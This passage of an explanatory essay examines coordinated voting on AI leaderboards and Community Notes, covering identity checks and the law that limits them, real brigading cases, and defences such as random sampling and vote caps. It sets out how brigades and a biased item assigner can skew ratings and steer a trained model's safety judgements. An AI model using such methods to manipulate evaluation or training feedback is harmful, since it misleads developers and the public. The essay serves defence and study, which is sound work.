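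People in countries with censorship often use VPNs to get around it, and a VPN makes an account look suspicious. Selective checks may therefore require identification from the people who have most to lose by giving it. A site should let them use a passkey, or a personhood credential from an issuer outside their government's reach. If neither is strong enough, the site can set the votes aside without asking who cast them.

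### Legal limits in 2026

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Discounting a leaderboard vote probably isn't significant enough, but suspending a paid annotator probably is. Adding a person who merely approves the software's decision may not avoid the rule. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on the score.

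The GDPR also generally prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Consent must be freely given, which is hard to argue if a face scan is the only way to keep an account. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the rules, including for face checks in which the data stay under the user's sole control.

The Digital Services Act covers platforms that publish what users post. A platform that suspends an account or restricts a post for breaking its rules must give reasons and disclose any use of automation. All but the smallest platforms must also accept complaints for at least six months afterwards, and may not let software alone decide them. It is less clear whether silently discounting a rating counts as a restriction.

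Paid annotators have stronger protection. The EU's Platform Work Directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to adopt national rules requiring a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. It also bars labour platforms from identifying a worker by searching a biometric database. That wording appears to let platforms compare a worker's face with the worker's own photograph, but would make it difficult to search all workers' faces for duplicates.

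In the United States, the rules depend heavily on the state. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's face. The company must delete the scan once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, so a site that scanned the faces of 1,000 Illinois voters without consent could owe at least $1 million.

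### A fair procedure

A fair procedure includes a choice of checks, a reason for the check, an appeal to a person and published error rates for each group. The choice matters because every method excludes some people, but all the options must prove the same thing. Having a choice may also make people more willing to take part. Twilio, which sells phone verification, reports that Reddit's mobile sign-ups rose by 14% in 2023 after Reddit added phone login as an option, whereas compulsory phone numbers tend to drive people away.

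The reason given for a verification request can be general, such as "several accounts appear to be voting together". Baymard's tests suggest that explaining why a site needs a phone number builds trust. The request should also say what data the site will keep and for how long, and what happens to the person's votes if they decline.

Having a person review appeals is practical when checks are rare. In the earlier example, selective checks drove away 198 honest people. If they had all appealed instead, at ten minutes each, staff would have needed 33 hours to review the appeals. Checking everybody drove away 9,900, whose appeals would have taken 1,650 hours. Attackers will appeal too, so staff should be able to ask for evidence, but they should accept alternatives to whatever the person couldn't provide during the original check.

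The site can publish error rates by group without asking people about their ethnicity or health, because it already knows each account's age, language, country and type of connection, and can estimate error rates from its random audits. Small groups need larger samples than their share of users would suggest. If an audit finds that the detector flagged 20 of 200 honest Hungarian-speaking voters, the rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 15%. That would be enough to show that the detector flags them more often than a population with a 2% rate. If it flagged 2 of 20, the interval would be about 1% to 32%, which is too wide to show a difference. These records don't identify users of assistive software, so the site would have to invite them to test the checks and report problems.

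## Handling real people who act together

An identity check can show that 300 accounts belong to 300 people, but not that those people decided independently. In the earlier rule for deciding whom to check, s is the share of attackers who pass. Every member of a brigade can pass, so s equals 1. The check removes nobody, so it has no benefit however suspicious the accounts look.

A check can increase a brigade's share of the vote if other voters are more likely to give up on it. Suppose a brigade of 300 organised voters joins 2,000 others, and the site asks everybody for a phone code. If 34% of the others give up, as people on unfamiliar devices did in Google's experiment, and the whole brigade completes the check, its share of the vote rises from 13% to 18.5%.

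A brigade on Community Notes doesn't need to be large to get notes published. In a simulation in *Needs More Ratings*, 10 established accounts acting together could get X's core scoring model to publish 18.3% of the waiting notes, and 20 could get it to publish 66.5%. The simulated accounts had viewpoints towards both ends of the scale. Most real brigades would come from one end, so they would probably find it harder to promote a note.

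### What is wrong with voting together

People who vote on a site are supposed to make a judgement, such as which answer is better or whether a note is helpful. Whether coordinated voting is wrong depends mainly on whether the voters still make that judgement and whether they hide that they are coordinating.

Hired voters are the clearest case. Somebody paid to vote for one model isn't comparing answers, and people who read the ranking don't know about the payment. The problem is that these voters are paid for a particular verdict, not that they are paid to rate answers, since AI developers openly pay annotators to do that.

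Followers of an influential account are harder to judge. Suppose a popular streamer asks fans to support one company's chatbot. If the fans learn to recognise the chatbot's style and vote for it whatever it writes, they are voting on the company rather than the answers. If the streamer instead only tells fans about the site and they compare the answers fairly, nobody has done anything wrong. The result will still overrepresent the streamer's audience, and correcting that is the operator's responsibility.

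Organised partisans usually believe in their cause. Someone who thinks a note is mistaken may mark it unhelpful and ask friends to read it, but marking a note unhelpful to protect a candidate while knowing it is accurate is a false rating, even though the click looks the same. Hiding coordination also does more harm on Community Notes than on most sites, because bridging-based scoring treats agreement between opponents as evidence that they reached it separately.

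A community may also honestly share a view. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes how OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI made the old model available again, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, the campaign responded with a press release under its own name. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), OpenAI said that only 0.1% of daily users still relied on the model. Even so, the company told users that it had considered feedback about GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Fortune (2026) reported.

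The campaigners deceived nobody in that case, because OpenAI knew what they wanted and how few people still used the model. If they had instead clicked thumbs-down on every GPT-5.2 answer, good or bad, OpenAI would have received their complaint as thousands of false judgements about recipes and code.

### Five accounts in a British election

The news site Indicator found that five accounts worked together during the 2024 UK election to remove corrective Community Notes from Conservative tweets. They targeted 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and by other accounts tied to the party and its candidates. This may be the first recorded political campaign to game Community Notes systematically, according to Indicator.

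Indicator based this on how the accounts behaved. They regularly posted notes saying that a tweet needed no correction, sometimes in exactly the same words, and they voted against 97% of the corrective notes on the same tweets. Two of the five were active almost only during the election. An unusually high share of the notes they targeted lost their helpful status.

The identical wording is the best evidence of coordination, since people who merely agree seldom write the same sentence. The 97% is weaker evidence, because loyal Conservatives acting alone might vote in much the same way. The effect of the five accounts is even harder to judge. Other Conservative supporters could also have voted against these notes, and notes on a party leader's tweets may be unusually likely to lose their status during an election. Indicator says only that the effort "appears" to have had an effect, and adds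 that the group didn't always succeed and that some of its arguments were correct.

Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts. The Conservative Party stood to benefit, but that doesn't show it organised the operation. The Conservative and Labour press offices and X did not respond to requests for comment. If one person controlled all five accounts, a check that each account belonged to a different person might have exposed them, but five volunteers would have passed it.

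X has extended its software to look for coordination between note writers and raters. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, X said the software prevents ratings with anomalous correlations "from contributing to notes achieving helpful status". As worded, this covers groups that try to get a note shown, but the British accounts were trying to get notes hidden.

Partisans can also keep notes hidden without coordinating. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta describes a post with 4.6 million views that made a false claim of election fraud. People and AI systems submitted more than 50 notes correcting it, but none appeared, although there were enough ratings. DiResta concludes that partisan disagreement can block a basic fact-check. If each rater acted alone, a coordination detector would have found nothing.

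### Asking a random sample

An operator that chooses at random whom to ask for feedback can limit a brigade's influence without identifying its members. X already compares its open ratings with ratings it requests from a sample of contributors.

Suppose a site has 40,000 eligible members, of whom 52% prefer model A and 48% model B. In an open vote, 2,000 of them split the same way. Then 300 more members, all real people, agree to vote for B.

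| Whose votes count | Votes from others | Votes from the group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open vote before the group joins | 2,000 | 0 | A by 80 |
| Open vote after the group joins | 2,000 | 300 | B by 220 |
| Random 5% of the votes cast | 100 | 15 | B by 11 |
| Random 5% of all members, everyone replies | 1,985 | 15 | A by 64 |
| Random 5% of all members, 20% of the others reply | 397 | 15 | Tie |
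| Random 5% of all members, 10% of the others reply | 199 | 15 | B by 7 |

The site has to draw its sample from everyone who could have voted, because the group would make up 13% of a sample of the votes already cast, just as it did in the full vote. When the site invites 2,000 members, about 15 of them belong to the group. If everyone invited replies, the group would need about 1,540 members to overturn A's lead, compared with 81 in the open vote.

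The defence depends heavily on how many people reply. Nearly all organised voters will answer an invitation, but most others may ignore it. In this example, B takes the lead if fewer than about 19% of the others reply. The site can send reminders, and it should publish the response rate with the result.

The results in the table are also averages. Even with full replies, chance alone would put B ahead in about 3% of samples without the group and 7% with it. A smaller sample would be less reliable, a serious problem for Community Notes, where many notes already have too few ratings.

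### Who chooses what people rate

Another defence is to let anybody take part but assign the items they rate. Volunteers who want to bury the same note then can't all rate it.

*CABAL* (2026) illustrates the danger of letting people choose what they review. In its simulation of academic peer review, reviewers bid for papers. Colluding reviewers bid for the papers they wanted to help, then gave inflated scores to the ones they won. Across the whole conference, the correlation between review scores and the papers' reference quality fell only from 0.804 to 0.775, because most of the damage was to the few papers the colluders had won. An operator who monitored only overall accuracy could easily miss such a brigade.

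Assigning items shifts power from the raters to whoever makes the assignments. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studied how far this person, called the collector, could steer an AI model if every rater answered honestly. The collector can't change any answers or the training method, and must keep each rater's workload and the number of raters per item the same. Some tests also fixed the demographic mix of each item's raters.

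Suppose Alice and Bob will each judge one chatbot response. Their past judgements suggest these chances of calling a response unsafe (the percentages are invented).

| | Health response | Politics response |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 80% | 30% |
| Bob | 40% | 70% |

If Alice judges politics and Bob judges health, the collector can expect 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 "unsafe" verdicts. If they swap, the expected number is 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. Both people do the same amount of work and tell the truth in either case, but a model trained on their answers after the swap will learn to be more cautious.

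Liu and colleagues' collector did this on a larger scale. It predicted each person's judgement of each new item from their past judgements of similar ones, then chose the permitted assignment with the highest or lowest predicted total. The collector benefits only from raters whose strictness varies with the subject, because a rater who is equally strict about everything adds the same amount to the total whichever items they are assigned.

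The researchers tested this on existing collections of judgements, so they could simulate an assignment by revealing only some of each person's answers. One collection, DICES, contains judgements about the safety of chatbot conversations. The table compares models trained when the collector wanted more "unsafe" verdicts with the average for six assignments that ignored past judgements.

| Test on DICES | Change in share of new responses flagged unsafe (percentage points) | 95% interval |
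|---|---|---|
| 104 people judging 3 items each, first split of the data | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| 104 people judging 3 items each, second split | +5.0 | 0.1 to 12.7 |
| 144 people judging 3 items each | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| 144 people judging 9 items each | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The first result is large, but the others suggest it is unusual. The last result also depends on which neutral assignments are used for comparison. With the researchers' two original ones, the change was −5.5 points. On average, models trained on the six neutral assignments in that test differed from one another on 13% of decisions. With only three judgements per item, chance has a large effect even when the assignment is impartial.

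The results were steadier on the second collection, in which 48 people had rated how hazardous driving videos looked. The collector could raise the model's predicted ratings by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale or lower them by 3.5. Raising them increased the share of videos flagged as highly hazardous by 12.5 percentage points, and lowering them reduced it by 9.5. The collector's influence came from knowing which people were strict about which content, because the gap between the model with raised ratings and the one with lowered ratings fell from 7.0 points to roughly zero when the researchers scrambled the link between each person's past ratings and the content of the videos.

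Liu and colleagues tested three defences:

- A public rule that ignored people's judgements fixed half of the assignments, and the collector chose the rest. This cut the gap on the videos from 7.0 points to 2.8, and from 9.0 to 3.5 with another type of model, without losing any ratings.
- Quotas fixed how many items of each kind a person judged. The gap on the videos was 5.0 points when the quotas grouped similar content, compared with 6.5 when the groups were arbitrary. On the chatbot conversations, the quotas had no clear benefit and made the gap wider on some measures.
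- Separate reference ratings corrected each model's average score. This cut the changes in the share of videos flagged from 12.5 and 9.5 percentage points to 5.6 and 3.8.

The experiments used small groups and recorded answers, and they don't show that any company has steered a model this way. They still give operators that assign items good reason to use a random rule that outsiders can check. Liu and colleagues recommend that audits record how many people took part, the assignment rules, and what information the person making the assignments had.

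### Weighting prompts and capping groups

Random assignment doesn't fully suit a leaderboard where visitors write their own prompts. Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering strategic prompting, in which every vote can be sincere, by giving each type of prompt equal weight, but the site would have to sort prompts by more than language. When the researchers used categories such as creativity and mathematics instead of language, strategic prompting still raised models by up to 14 places. A surge of mathematics questions is also harder to notice than a surge of Hungarian ones.

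Weighting categories equally also gives each vote in a small category more influence. If a leaderboard has 100,000 votes in 40 languages, each language determines 2.5% of the score. In a language with only 100 votes, each vote counts 25 times as much as the average vote, so a brigade would target that language. It would be safer to base the weights on how often people use each language and to combine categories that have few votes.

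A site can also cap the influence of any one group. Social Media Today interprets X's update in this way, saying that the system now treats coordinated ratings as if they came from a single user. A less drastic cap could use a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the size of the group and r is the correlation between two members' votes. If r is 1, the members always vote alike and the group counts as one voter. If r is 0, every vote counts in full. With 300 members and an r of only 0.1, the group counts as about ten voters. In the open vote above, A would then keep its lead, with 1,040 votes to B's 970.

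Unlike sampling, a cap works only if the operator can tell who belongs to the group. The operator should estimate r from earlier votes, because agreement on a single item may just mean that one answer was better. But 300 people who met in a group chat yesterday have no earlier votes in common. A cap also treats a brigade the same as a community whose members agree for good reasons.

### Is organising a form of manipulation?

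People who regard all coordinated voting as manipulation have a strong statistical argument. A ranking is informative because many people have judged separately, and 300 people following one instruction add little more information than one person would. Their votes make the ranking as misleading as votes from 300 fake accounts would. Tolerating brigades also rewards whoever has the most time, money or followers, and gives everyone else a reason to organise in self-defence. Selvam and colleagues note that X's rules already prohibit coordinated manipulation of the platform and that X may suspend accounts that take part.

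The opposing argument is that users have little say in systems that affect them, so organising to influence a chatbot is no more suspect than joining a trade union or a political party. Researchers call it algorithmic collective action when users coordinate changes to their data to steer a model. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) presents it as a complement to government policy and companies' own design choices. Even without coordination, an open vote isn't a neutral measure of opinion, because it counts only those who chose to take part.

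Supporters of organising also fear that anomaly detection will silence minorities, because it tends to flag people with unusual tastes. Minorities may also have the most reason to organise, because they are too few to affect the result when they act individually.

Some evidence suggests that collective action can be fairly harmless. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which a music recommender's training data included participants' playlists with one extra song inserted. The system then recommended the song more often, while recommendations to other users stayed largely the same. But a record company that paid people to add the song could presumably achieve the same effect, so the result doesn't show that every such campaign is legitimate.

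Community Notes provides better evidence of harm, because hiding an accurate note keeps every reader from seeing it. But in simulations by Truong and colleagues, bad raters could break the system without coordinating. This result and the Los Angeles case suggest that banning coordination would solve only part of the problem.

Detectors of coordination could plausibly flag honest minority communities by mistake, but this is largely untested, and there seem to be no published figures on how often it happens. Cloudflare's finding about shared internet addresses shows that filters can burden some regions unfairly, but that study covered only bot filters. An operator could measure the error rate by running its detector on the past votes of groups it has good reason to think honest, such as speakers of a less common language, and could publish the results.

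The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of vote. If a developer wants to know how warm a chatbot should sound, an organised group's preference is relevant, and the developer mainly needs to know how many people share it. But the number of people who want a note hidden has no bearing on whether the note is accurate. For questions of taste, a site could let groups register openly, then publish their votes as a separate total. A campaign like #Keep4o would lose little by registering, whereas a company that had hired its voters would have to admit that or keep hiding them.
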